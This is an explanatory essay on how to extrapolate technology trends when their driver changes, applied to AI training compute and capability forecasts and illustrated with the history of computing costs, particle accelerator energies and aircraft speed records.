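# Extrapolating a trend when what drives it changes

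## What it means for a trend to change its driver

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown and assumes it will keep growing at that rate. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a given area of computer chip doubles roughly every two years. The venture investor Henry Kressel writes in *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, that the law held for about five decades. Forecasters now treat AI in much the same way, extending past growth in the computing power used to train AI systems and in the difficulty of the tasks those systems can do.

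A trend's metric is the quantity on the graph, and its driver is the mechanism or input that produces most of the growth in a given period. The driver changes when a different mechanism or input begins to produce most of the growth, even if the metric stays the same. For example, aircraft speed records rose with better propeller planes and later with jets, but a graph of the records alone does not show when jets took over. A change of driver makes forecasting harder because the past growth rate is evidence about the old driver and may be weak evidence about the new one.

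### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over every period of equal length. If it starts at 1 and doubles each year, it reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. On ordinary axes, the curve looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply, so forecasters usually draw it on a log plot, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on this plot. A steeper line means faster growth, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

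The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If the quantity multiplies by g each year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 1.41× a year gives a doubling time of about two years, which is the pace of Moore's law.

Straight lines on log plots are common in technology. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) models the performance of each technology as an exponential function of time, with its own rate, and reports that every domain studied behaves this way. Time is the only variable in that equation, but it stands in for the actual causes of improvement, such as scientific advances, larger production and borrowings from other fields. The equation fits equally well whether one of these caused all the improvement or different ones caused it at different times.

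### Splitting a trend into its factors

Decomposition makes some of this visible again. It means writing the quantity as a product of factors, so that its logarithmic growth rate is the sum of theirs.

Suppose a company's stock of computing power doubles every year because its spending grows 1.6× a year and its computing per dollar grows 1.25×. In natural logarithms, spending contributes 0.47 and computing per dollar contributes 0.22, which add up to 0.69, the logarithm of 2. Spending therefore supplies about two thirds of the growth and is the driver.

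If the company's annual spending stops growing while efficiency still improves by 1.25× a year, the doubling time rises from 12 months to about 37. Over five years the company gains a factor of 3 rather than the 32 projected by the old trend. If efficiency had stalled instead, the doubling time would have risen to only about 18 months. The graph up to the stall is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it alone which slowdown was possible.

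When a real trend is split into parts, the measured parts may not multiply exactly to the total. The research group Epoch AI split the growth of training compute, the number of operations used to train an AI model, into three parts. Chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of training runs 1.53×. These multiply to about 3.6×, somewhat below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because the records for each part cover different models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

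Longer runs cannot keep supplying a third of the growth forever. Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so beyond a certain run length a developer gets better results by starting later and using the improved versions. Epoch AI put that length at about nine months and estimated that training runs would reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without growth in run length, the product above falls to 2.4× a year, and the doubling time rises from a little over six months to nearly ten.

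That calculation holds the other factors fixed, but they may change. As Epoch AI points out, developers who can no longer lengthen their training runs could buy chips faster, and total growth might hardly change. In the company example, by contrast, some of the spending may pay for research that makes computing more efficient. A stall in spending would then eventually slow efficiency gains too, and the estimate of 37 months would be too optimistic.

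### S-curves in succession

Many individual technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a limit. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* treats this as the usual pattern, since growth generally meets some physical, technological, economic or social limit. It treats Moore's law as an important exception.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. For the logistic curve, the standard mathematical version, the shortfall below a pure exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling reached. A technology at 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential, a gap that ordinary scatter in the data would hide. At half its ceiling it is 50% below, which is only one doubling time behind. Estimates of the ceiling from early data are therefore unreliable. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford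 thesis on energy forecasting, also identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves.

A series of S-curves can approximate a single exponential. Suppose a technology levels off after ten years, just as a replacement arrives with a ceiling ten times as high. Ten years later, another replacement raises the ceiling tenfold again. On a log plot, the best performance available at each date forms a slightly wavy line that rises tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years. Forecasters call the smooth curve that touches each S-curve an envelope, a term MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* explains in a guide to forecasting methods.

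The steady slope depends on when the replacements arrive. If they come every twenty years, the long-run doubling time is six years, with long flat stretches between the rises. If they stop coming, the line levels off at the last ceiling. The shape of one S-curve does not guarantee that the next will arrive on time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make this point about AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, where they interpret extrapolating recent progress as predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming.

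The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks that when one technology reaches its limits, another will generally take over and continue the trend. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of long-range AI prediction, describes his view as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before. Speaking in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil used the vacuum tube as his example. Engineers shrank tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then the transistor, a different kind of device, replaced them. He said that at least twenty technologies were candidates to replace the flat silicon chip, though one could not necessarily tell which would succeed. His favourite was the carbon nanotube, which has not displaced silicon.

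What counts as one technology also matters. Modis (2007) argues that using S-curves properly requires a well-defined "species" that multiplies within a finite niche, but concedes that it can be hard to say what the species is. For example, vacuum tubes have a ceiling, while computing as a whole has no obvious one. A forecaster who chooses the broader category has already assumed that something will replace the tube.

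### Two ways to extrapolate

Some forecasters extend the past growth rate without saying what will produce it, because new drivers have kept appearing. Others consider only the drivers they can identify, and work out how fast each can grow and for how long.

The best argument for extrapolating a trend is that people who predict a slowdown tend to predict it too early. Scott Alexander collects examples in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to flatten, but it did not. Wagenvoort likewise finds that energy forecasts systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. Alexander's last example is the analysis by Ge and colleagues, who fitted an S-curve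 to AI progress and found that its turning point had already passed. Shortly afterward, a new model overshot the curve.

Forecasters are likely to make this kind of mistake because the drivers they can name are mostly ones that already exist. The limits of those drivers are often well understood, while whatever will replace them may not have been invented yet. A forecaster who counts only the known drivers gives the replacement a growth rate of zero, which always pushes the forecast toward a slowdown.

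For trends that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it already has. In one common form of the law, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting another s years. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, it is seven years old, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%.

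I find the choice of starting date more important than the formula.

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. If their arrival counts as a change of driver and the trend's age is measured from then, the trend was about 20 months old at the time of the post, and the same formula gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years. Alexander's rule measures age from the last change in the trend's shape. A smooth change of driver doesn't alter that shape, so the rule already assumes that such a change doesn't affect how long the trend will last.

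*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* (If Anyone Builds It) doubts that anyone can forecast such AI from trends, but accepts that extending a long-steady line by a year or two often works reasonably well. It objects that nobody can tell from the height of a line what will happen in the world when the line gets there.

The argument for trusting only named drivers is that growth has to come from somewhere. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work this out for a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In their model it depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. In symbols:

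growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute)

Here ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, λ measures how strongly research responds to more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If ε, λ and β are constant and training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Algorithmic progress cannot make up for the slower growth in compute, because it depends on compute too.

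Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is roughly constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On a log-log plot, time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They then made a forecast using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the trend simply continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. They do not consider the evidence decisive, and they assume that AI cannot speed up its own research without more compute.

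Naming a trend's drivers can also help forecasters anticipate a slowdown before it appears in the data. Edelman and Ho's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025) started from OpenAI's stock of compute, which was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year. Extending that trend gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. A company can rent chips almost at once, but a data centre takes a year or two to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting, which moved the date to around 2035. They acknowledged that the effect could be smaller, since determined builders can shorten the waits.

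Some experiments have tested whether knowing the causes of a trend improves forecasts. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) had forecasters classify the forces acting on a trend, for example as pushing it up or holding it back, and used the answers to weight several extrapolations, which improved average accuracy. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong (2005) reports a test on 12 annual series, including road accidents and computer sales, in which forecasters split each series into parts and forecast the parts separately. Splitting cut the typical error by more than half in the nine series that at least partly met two conditions: the forces within each part pushed in the same direction, and the parts were fairly easy to forecast. It had little effect in the other three.

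The second condition is the hard one to meet for technology. A forecaster can often work out when an existing driver will run out, but whatever comes next is also one of the parts to forecast, and it has no history to extrapolate. Both methods give about the same forecast until the existing driver reaches its limit. After that, their forecasts differ almost entirely because of different assumptions about how likely a replacement is and how soon it will come.

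### What can happen at a change of driver

Recent government reports group AI scenarios by rate of progress. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) considers progress that stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses three similar groups without the stall. Any trend that loses its driver can have the same four outcomes, or a fifth in which growth continues only under a different metric. The company whose spending stalls can illustrate all five.

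| Outcome | What happens after spending stalls | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate | A new driver adds 1.6× a year | 12 months |
| Faster | A new driver adds 2× a year | About 9 months |
| Slower | Nothing replaces spending; efficiency still grows 1.25× | About 37 months |
| Stop | Efficiency reaches its limit as well | None |
| Different metric | Computing power stops growing, but the company gets more useful work from it | Depends on the new metric |

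Computer chips are a real example of a change of metric. Kressel reports that industry sources expect transistor density to double over the next ten years, whereas under Moore's law it doubled every two. He argues that computing systems are still improving quickly because engineers now stack circuits in three dimensions and place memory closer to processors. Both can be true, but better computers don't make a failed forecast about density correct. Someone who picks the metric afterwards can nearly always find one that kept growing, and Kressel himself says that no reliable general metric of computing progress exists.

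To work out what happened to a particular trend, and whether anyone could have seen it coming, one needs to know:

- Which metric did people plot, and did they keep to it?
- Which driver supplied most of the growth, and how large was its share?
- What limit did that driver face, whether in physics, engineering, money or demand?
- What replaced it, if anything did, and how fast did the replacement grow?
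- How much of this was visible beforehand, including the limit, its likely date and any candidates to take over?

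## Computing power from mechanical calculators to microchips

Between the late nineteenth century and the early 2000s, the cost of a calculation fell about a trillionfold. Over the same period, engineers replaced the basic machinery of computing several times, moving from gears to microchips. Forecasters often cite this history as evidence that a trend can continue after its original drivers are gone. They usually plot price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys.

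### From gears to silicon

Blaise Pascal built a calculating machine in 1642, but such machines were rare for another two centuries. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimates that inventors made fewer than 100 working ones before 1800. Office adding machines with keys arrived in the 1880s. In a 1909 test by Burroughs, which sold them, a clerk with a machine added a column of figures six times as fast as by hand. Later models used electric motors, but they still had wheels and levers that took time to move. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 completed less than one cycle a second.

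Relays are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Computers built from them appear in Nordhaus's data only from 1939 to 1944. Relays were faster than gears, but a piece of metal still had to move at every step.

Vacuum tubes, used in computers from 1942 to 1961, switch current with no moving parts. The typical machine of the 1940s ran at 25,000 cycles a second, over 30,000 times the pre-war rate. But each tube contains a heated element that uses power and eventually burns out, so a computer with thousands of tubes ran hot and failed often.

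Transistors do the same job as vacuum tubes, but in a piece of solid material. Researchers invented them in 1947, and computer makers adopted them in the mid-1950s. They were smaller, cooler and more reliable than tubes, but manufacturers still had to make each one separately and wire it to the others, so large machines remained expensive to assemble.

Integrated circuits, which date from about 1958, removed most of that work by putting many transistors and their wiring on one chip. The first microprocessor, a whole processor on a single chip, followed in 1971. Engineers improved chips mainly by shrinking the transistors, and Gordon Moore's 1965 and 1975 forecasts relied on this process. Heat and the size of atoms limit how far shrinking can go.

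### Kurzweil's five paradigms

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought for 49 famous calculators and computers. It divided them into five "paradigms", or basic methods of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits.

His points curve upward even on a log plot. By his account, price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to feedback: better computers help engineers design better computers, while spending on computing also grows. If W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending and c is a constant, his assumptions amount to:

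growth of W per year = c × N × W

Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge. With constant spending, both grow exponentially. If spending grows exponentially too, their growth rate also rises exponentially. The equation has no term for the device used. Kurzweil keeps c constant, which rules out the possibility that new ideas get harder to find.

The resulting curve reached 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, his estimate of the capacity of a human brain, around 2023. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares chips available that year. The best of them, Nvidia's H100, delivered about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second per $1,000, roughly 150 times less than the forecast. Growth from the curve's value for 2000 to the H100's works out to a doubling about every 18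 months, although the two figures count somewhat different operations. Price-performance had kept growing exponentially, but without the predicted acceleration.

### Nordhaus's longer series

Nordhaus collected price and performance data for 253 devices. He measured computing power relative to a person with a pencil who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so he linked several. He used addition time up to about 1944, then formulas combining arithmetic speed with features such as memory, and finally benchmark programs.

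Linking tests this way can introduce errors that build up, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as the person with a pencil, close to the 410 billion in the linked index.

To get a cost per calculation, Nordhaus spread the cost of owning each machine over 2,000 hours of use a year and added estimates of running costs. He reports logarithmic rates of decline, so a rate of 69% a year means the cost halves every year.

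| Period | Main devices | Decline in cost (log % a year) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical and electromechanical machines | 0.6 | About 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45.1 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | Tubes, then transistors | 42.5 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 36.3 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors | 21.6 | 39 months |
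| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 74.3 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 60.8 | 14 months |

The decline in the cost of computing before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero. Nordhaus tested for a structural break and found that 1944 fitted best, though nearby years fitted almost as well. The change to electronics therefore started the rapid fall in costs. A forecaster who extended the earlier slope from 1944 would have expected costs to fall by about a third by 2006, but they fell by a factor of several hundred billion.

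Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted 150 computers and reported a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus estimates a smaller gain, perhaps tenfold, from skilled clerks to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. He warns that his early data are crude and considers the figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940.

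A 1946 contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan supports the lower figure. The abacus champion won four of the five events, and Nordhaus estimates that a champion with an abacus was only about four and a half times as fast as a person calculating by hand. Together, these findings are hard to reconcile with a thousandfold gain, at least for office calculators.

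Even on Kurzweil's figures, the growth rate changed too much for simple extrapolation to work. His fitted curve rises about two-billion-fold between 1950 and 2000. A forecaster in 1950 who assumed that the earlier three-year doubling time would continue would have predicted a rise of about 100,000-fold, which is too low by a factor of about 20,000.

After 1945, changes in the growth rate of computing power no longer coincided with changes in the type of device. Nordhaus found no clear change when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The sharpest later acceleration began around 1985, when microprocessors were already well established. He could not explain an earlier slowdown, which falls in somewhat different decades under his two methods.

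Price-performance improves when machines become faster or cheaper, and the main source of improvement could change even when the type of device stayed the same. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the typical machine in Nordhaus's sample only doubled in power, while the cost of each unit of power fell more than twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, faster machines accounted for about a quarter of that improvement and cheaper machines for the rest. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, faster machines accounted for over 70% of the improvement.

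### Technology jumping

Business strategists call a well-timed move from one S-curve to the next "technology jumping". A company improves its current technology until further gains become small and expensive, then switches to a newer one that is starting to improve quickly. Andy Grove, who led Intel, thought it was time to switch when a new technology did the same job ten times better. If competing firms all do this, the performance of the best computer on the market follows the envelope of successive S-curves.

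A forecaster can name the likely replacement for a technology only if that replacement is already in development. Relays were used in telephone exchanges and tubes in radios before engineers built computers from them, and transistors were in commercial use before tube computers disappeared. A forecaster worried about the limits of tubes in 1955 could have named the likely replacement, but one worried about the limits of gears in 1900 could not have, because the tubes that later served as switches did not yet exist.

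Buyers must also want the same service from the new device. In 1959, IBM introduced the 7090, a transistor version of its tube-based 709 that could run the older machine's programs, so customers could switch without rewriting them. Sales also help pay for the next generation, which matters especially in chipmaking, where the cost of a new factory has doubled about every four years. If the replacement suits only some of the old customers, it may not earn enough to keep improving at the old rate.

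### Will the next technology arrive?

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to continue the trend "without missing a beat", as quoted in The New York Review of Books. He based this partly on the four earlier handovers between his five paradigms. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a run of successes will continue, gives a fifth handover a 5/6 chance of succeeding after four successes in four attempts. That is probably too high, since computing became a famous example because its handovers succeeded.

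The economist Arnold Kling objects that Kurzweil gives no reason for the next technology to improve at the old rate. He points out that economists consider it dangerous to extrapolate from a variable's own past during structural change. Nordhaus's data support him. When electronics replaced gears, the annual rate of decline in the cost of computing rose from under 1% to about 45%, but it changed little when transistors replaced tubes. A forecaster could not have learned from either change how fast the next technology would improve.

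If some deeper law produced the trend, the choice of device would matter less. Carver Mead, the engineer who named Moore's law, thought it lasted because people in the industry believed in it and worked to make it come true. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the writer Kevin Kelly replies that belief cannot be the whole explanation, because Kurzweil's curve begins around 1900, long before the industry had any targets to meet. Nordhaus's series weakens this reply, since it shows almost no growth before the 1940s. But belief in Moore's law still cannot explain the two decades of rapid growth between 1945 and Moore's first paper.

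Kurzweil thought three-dimensional circuits were the obvious sixth paradigm. He also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing among the technologies that could keep the trend going. Around 2010, the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games, took the lead in price-performance. A GPU is still an integrated circuit made of silicon transistors, but it does many simple calculations at once, so one could call it a sixth paradigm or a continuation of the fifth. If forecasters can decide afterwards what counts as a new paradigm, they can treat almost any improvement as confirmation of their prediction that one will arrive.

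### Choosing the metric and the machines

The same problem affects the choice of metric. Moore counted components on a chip. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* points out that later writers extended his law to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond his original assumptions. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that speed per dollar was the best measure because it captures improvements in computer design as well as in chips. That is reasonable, but he could already see that speed per dollar had kept rising. Economists began studying computer prices only around 1953, so nobody in 1940 was tracking the trend he later drew.

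Choosing which machines to plot can also make a trend look smoother. Kurzweil's 49 machines were famous ones. The venture investor Steve Jurvetson publishes an updated version of the chart, and in *The Moores Law Update for 128 Years* (2024) he acknowledges that thousands of unplotted machines fall below the line, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. One point on his chart is a prediction for 2026. Plotting only the best machine of each period is legitimate as long as readers do not mistake it for what a typical buyer got.

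Jurvetson defends price-performance as the metric by arguing that customers buy computing speed and data storage, and few care how many transistors a chip contains. This is a good reason to prefer it to transistor counts, and it explains why tubes and transistors can be plotted on the same graph. However, the argument assumes that buyers can use whichever machine is best. GPUs suit work that can be split into many parallel pieces, such as training neural networks, but they help much less when each step depends on the one before.

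Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using prices of processor chips where he had used prices of whole computers. For conventional processors, the cost of computing halved about every 18 months from 2000 to 2005 and every three and a half years from 2005 to 2015. At the average pace from 2015 to 2022, halving would take about 21 years, and on one benchmark for single tasks the cost rose. The cost of GPU computing, meanwhile, was still halving in under four years.

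Coyle and Hampton then combined the costs of the two kinds of chip. They had no data on how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs, so they tried several assumptions. The combined cost was halving about every 16 years if the GPU share had reached 5% by 2022, and in less than four years if it had reached 50%.

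## Particle accelerators and aircraft speed

Particle accelerators use electric fields to give particles such as protons and electrons very high energies, so that physicists can collide them and study what comes out. The record energy grew exponentially for about sixty years from around 1930, while engineers repeatedly switched to new types of machine. Aircraft speeds doubled about every ten years for half a century, as jets took over from propellers. Like the trend in computing, both trends outlasted several drivers, but both then stopped.

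### The Livingston plot

M. Stanley Livingston, the physicist who built the first cyclotron, plotted the energy of each new accelerator against the year it first ran. In a 1962 book quoted in *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009), he wrote that the upper edge of the points was nearly a straight line on a log plot, rising tenfold every six years. That means energy doubled about every 22 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. *Big and Small* (2010) describes the line as the envelope of a series of accelerator technologies.

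The first accelerators were electrostatic, meaning they pushed particles across a single high voltage. Bryant explains in *History and Applications of Accelerators* that a particle could cross this voltage only once, so more energy required more voltage, and very high voltages cause sparks. In 1928, Rolf Wideröe avoided this problem by applying an alternating voltage of 25,000 volts twice. His potassium ions reached 50,000 electronvolts (eV), the energy an electron gains from 50,000 volts.

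Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron used a magnet to bend particles into a spiral, so they crossed the same voltage on every turn. By 1932 his protons had reached over a million eV. But a particle close to the speed of light gains energy while hardly gaining speed, so each turn of the widening spiral takes longer and the particle falls out of step with the voltage. Varying the frequency of the voltage fixed the timing, but the magnet still had to cover the whole spiral, which made large cyclotrons very heavy.

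In a synchrotron, the magnetic field strengthens as the particles gain energy, which keeps them on a ring of constant size, so magnets are needed only along the ring. The early magnets were still bulky because the beam spread out as it circulated. Zhang's *Introduction of Accelerator History* dates strong focusing to 1952. This technique uses alternating magnets to squeeze the beam into a narrow pipe. The narrower pipe allowed smaller magnets, which made much larger rings affordable.

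Synchrotrons at first fired their beams at stationary targets, which wastes most of the energy on pushing the debris forward. Colliders, which first ran in the early 1960s, aim two beams at each other. Superconducting magnets later let a ring of the same size hold more energetic protons. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020), none of these changes made energy jump by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress. Computing's change from gears to electronics was far more abrupt.

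### How colliders changed the plot

Livingston plotted the energy of the beam, but the creation of new particles depends on the collision energy, the part available when two particles meet. For a beam of protons with energy E hitting stationary protons, Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, give an approximate formula:

collision energy ≈ √(2 × E × mc²)

Here mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 1 GeV (a billion eV). A 7,000 GeV beam therefore gives a collision energy of only about 120 GeV. Two such beams meeting head-on give 14,000 GeV, or 14 TeV.

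Physicists often put colliders on the same graph as older machines by calculating the beam energy that would produce the same collision energy with a stationary target. This fixed-target equivalent is the square of the collision energy divided by 2mc², where m is the mass of the target particle. Squaring a quantity doubles its slope on a log plot, so tenfold growth in collision energy appears as hundredfold growth. The effect is large for the two most powerful colliders, the Tevatron near Chicago and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva.

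| Metric | Tevatron | LHC, as designed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of each beam | 0.98 TeV | 7 TeV | 7 |
| Collision energy | 1.96 TeV | 14 TeV | 7 |
| Fixed-target equivalent | About 2,000 TeV | About 100,000 TeV | 50 |

The conversion is reasonable, since colliders gave physicists collisions that no affordable fixed-target machine could have matched. But it hides how much growth in beam energy itself had slowed. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) compares Lawrence's 1932 cyclotron, at 1.22 million eV, with the LHC, whose beams had reached 6.5 TeV. Beam energy therefore grew about five-million-fold in some eight decades, or tenfold every 12 years, which is half of Livingston's pace.

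The date of the slowdown also depends on which metric and trend line are used. According to Shiltsev and Zimmermann, collision energy rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s. If it had kept rising at that pace after the Tevatron began operating in 1987, a 14 TeV collider would have arrived around 1996. The LHC, which was designed for that energy, began operating in 2009.

In *High Energy Colliders*, written while the LHC was under construction, Palmer and Gallardo instead fitted a line to six decades of fixed-target equivalent energies. The line rose about 33× per decade, and they expected the LHC to fall almost exactly on it. It does reach the LHC's design energy in about 2009, but no more powerful machine has followed. Extended to 2026, the line implies a collision energy of about 270 TeV, nearly twenty times the LHC's design energy.

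### Why accelerators stopped growing

Palmer and Gallardo also attribute a millionfold gain to spending and another millionfold to new ideas, so spending supplied half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. It rose from a few thousand dollars for a 1930 machine to a few billion for the LHC, or about tenfold every 12 years. After another 25 years at that rate, a machine would have cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending is also a major driver of AI training compute, which faces its own limits.

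Much of the money was spent on making accelerators larger. The LHC is about 30,000 times as wide as Lawrence's cyclotron, and *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* attributes only two to three of the nearly seven orders of magnitude gained in beam energy to better technology. A proton ring's energy depends on its radius and the strength of its magnets. Between CERN's first proton collider, which opened in 1971, and the LHC, magnetic fields rose at least fourfold, while the ring's circumference grew 28-fold.

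The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was the American attempt to continue the trend. Its 87 km ring in Texas would have produced 40 TeV collisions. If it had opened around 2000, it would have kept collision energy growing tenfold per decade from the Tevatron, but it was "a decade too early" on Palmer and Gallardo's slower trend line. Congress cancelled it in October 1993. *A farewell to particles* (2023) reports that the estimated cost had by then risen from $5.9 billion to $11 billion and that workers had dug 23 km of tunnel.

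The historian Michael Riordan lists the main causes of the SSC's cancellation as cost overruns, a lack of foreign contributions and the end of the Cold War. In *A bridge too far* (2016), he argues that the project was too expensive for one country. He estimates that building on a new site in Texas, rather than beside the Tevatron, added about $2 billion, and he thinks a collider of half the energy would probably have survived. The cancellation therefore seems to have been avoidable. But he also notes that the SSC would have had over 20 times the Tevatron's energy at nearly 20 times its cost, so almost all of the increase would have come from spending more, with little improvement in energy per dollar.

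Even if Congress had kept paying for the SSC, cost would probably have ended the trend. At tenfold growth per decade, the SSC's successor would have needed to reach 400 TeV by about 2010. Shiltsev (2014), in *High-energy Particle Colliders*, fitted a formula to the costs of 15 large accelerators. In this formula, the cost of the accelerating equipment and magnets rises with the square root of energy. With superconducting magnets, these components alone would cost about $60 billion at 400 TeV, though this figure is rough because 400 TeV is far above the energies of the machines used to fit the formula. Shiltsev put the affordable total at about $10 billion, based on a world particle-physics budget of $3 billion a year, of which at most a third could go to building the next big collider.

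Physics does impose a harder limit on electron rings, because electrons lose energy as radiation when they turn. At a given radius, the loss per turn rises with the fourth power of the energy. CERN's 27 km electron ring reached about 0.2 TeV, and Palmer and Gallardo calculate that 0.5 TeV would require a 170 km ring. Protons are much heavier and radiate far less. Lack of money stopped the growth of proton colliders well before physics made a larger one impossible. *The Quest for Understanding* (2024) proposes reviving the 40 TeV collider with magnets that engineers can now build, at an estimated $10–20 billion.

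Demand also changed from the 1990s, when many physicists wanted more collisions rather than more energetic ones, to study rare events. New electron colliders ran at lower energies but with far higher luminosity, which measures how many collisions a machine can produce. Shiltsev and Zimmermann report that the best luminosity rose more than a millionfold in fifty years. A forecaster could count this as continued progress only by switching the metric from energy to luminosity.

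The Livingston plot gave little warning of the stop, because the points stayed near the line until the machines became too expensive. The cost of each new machine gave more warning. In *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, Tigner (1981), who later led the SSC's design group, warned of the "dire necessity" of finding cheaper ways to accelerate particles, 12 years before the SSC was cancelled. One candidate was waves in plasma, which can accelerate particles over much shorter distances than ordinary equipment. Experiments had shown this over distances of up to about a metre by 2014, but Shiltsev reports that a collider would still need components more than ten times cheaper.

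Extrapolation continued after the cancellation. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, King's paper for a 1999 workshop, outlined five colliders after the LHC that would keep to the historical rate and reach 1,000 TeV by the early 2040s. King presented this as a plausible scenario rather than a prediction, and considered whether the world could afford it. Nobody has built any of the five.

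### The Air Force's speed curve

The fastest aircraft flew at about 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h in 1953, according to The Technium, a doubling every 11 years. Most of this growth came from propeller aircraft. Propeller tips move faster than the aircraft, so they approach the speed of sound first, and the propeller loses efficiency. Jet engines removed that limit, and by 1953 planes were flying faster than sound. The next obstacle was heat from air friction and compression, which a magazine of the Aerospace Industries Association was calling the "thermal barrier" by 1954. Rockets could avoid it by leaving the atmosphere, since they carry their own oxygen.

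In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961) describes a curve of the highest speeds people had reached with any vehicle, drawn in 1953 by members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. He says they used it to predict orbital speed in late 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth's gravity, shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and sent a probe past the Moon in January 1959.

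The forecast is impressive if Stine reported it correctly. He knew the Office's former chief, but he wrote after Sputnik. The Technium repeats the story from Damien Broderick's later book *The Spike*, so its version is not independent evidence.

A straight line through the aircraft records would not have predicted orbital speed in 1957. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, and doubling every decade from 1,215 km/h in 1953 reaches it in 1998. By Stine's account, the curve bent upward even on a log plot, because each new kind of vehicle improved faster than the one before. The forecast also depended on which vehicles were plotted. The Technium says that none of the technology for spaceflight existed in 1953, but Germany's V-2 rocket had exceeded 5,000 km/h during the Second World War, so a graph that included rockets would already have shown the next driver of the trend.

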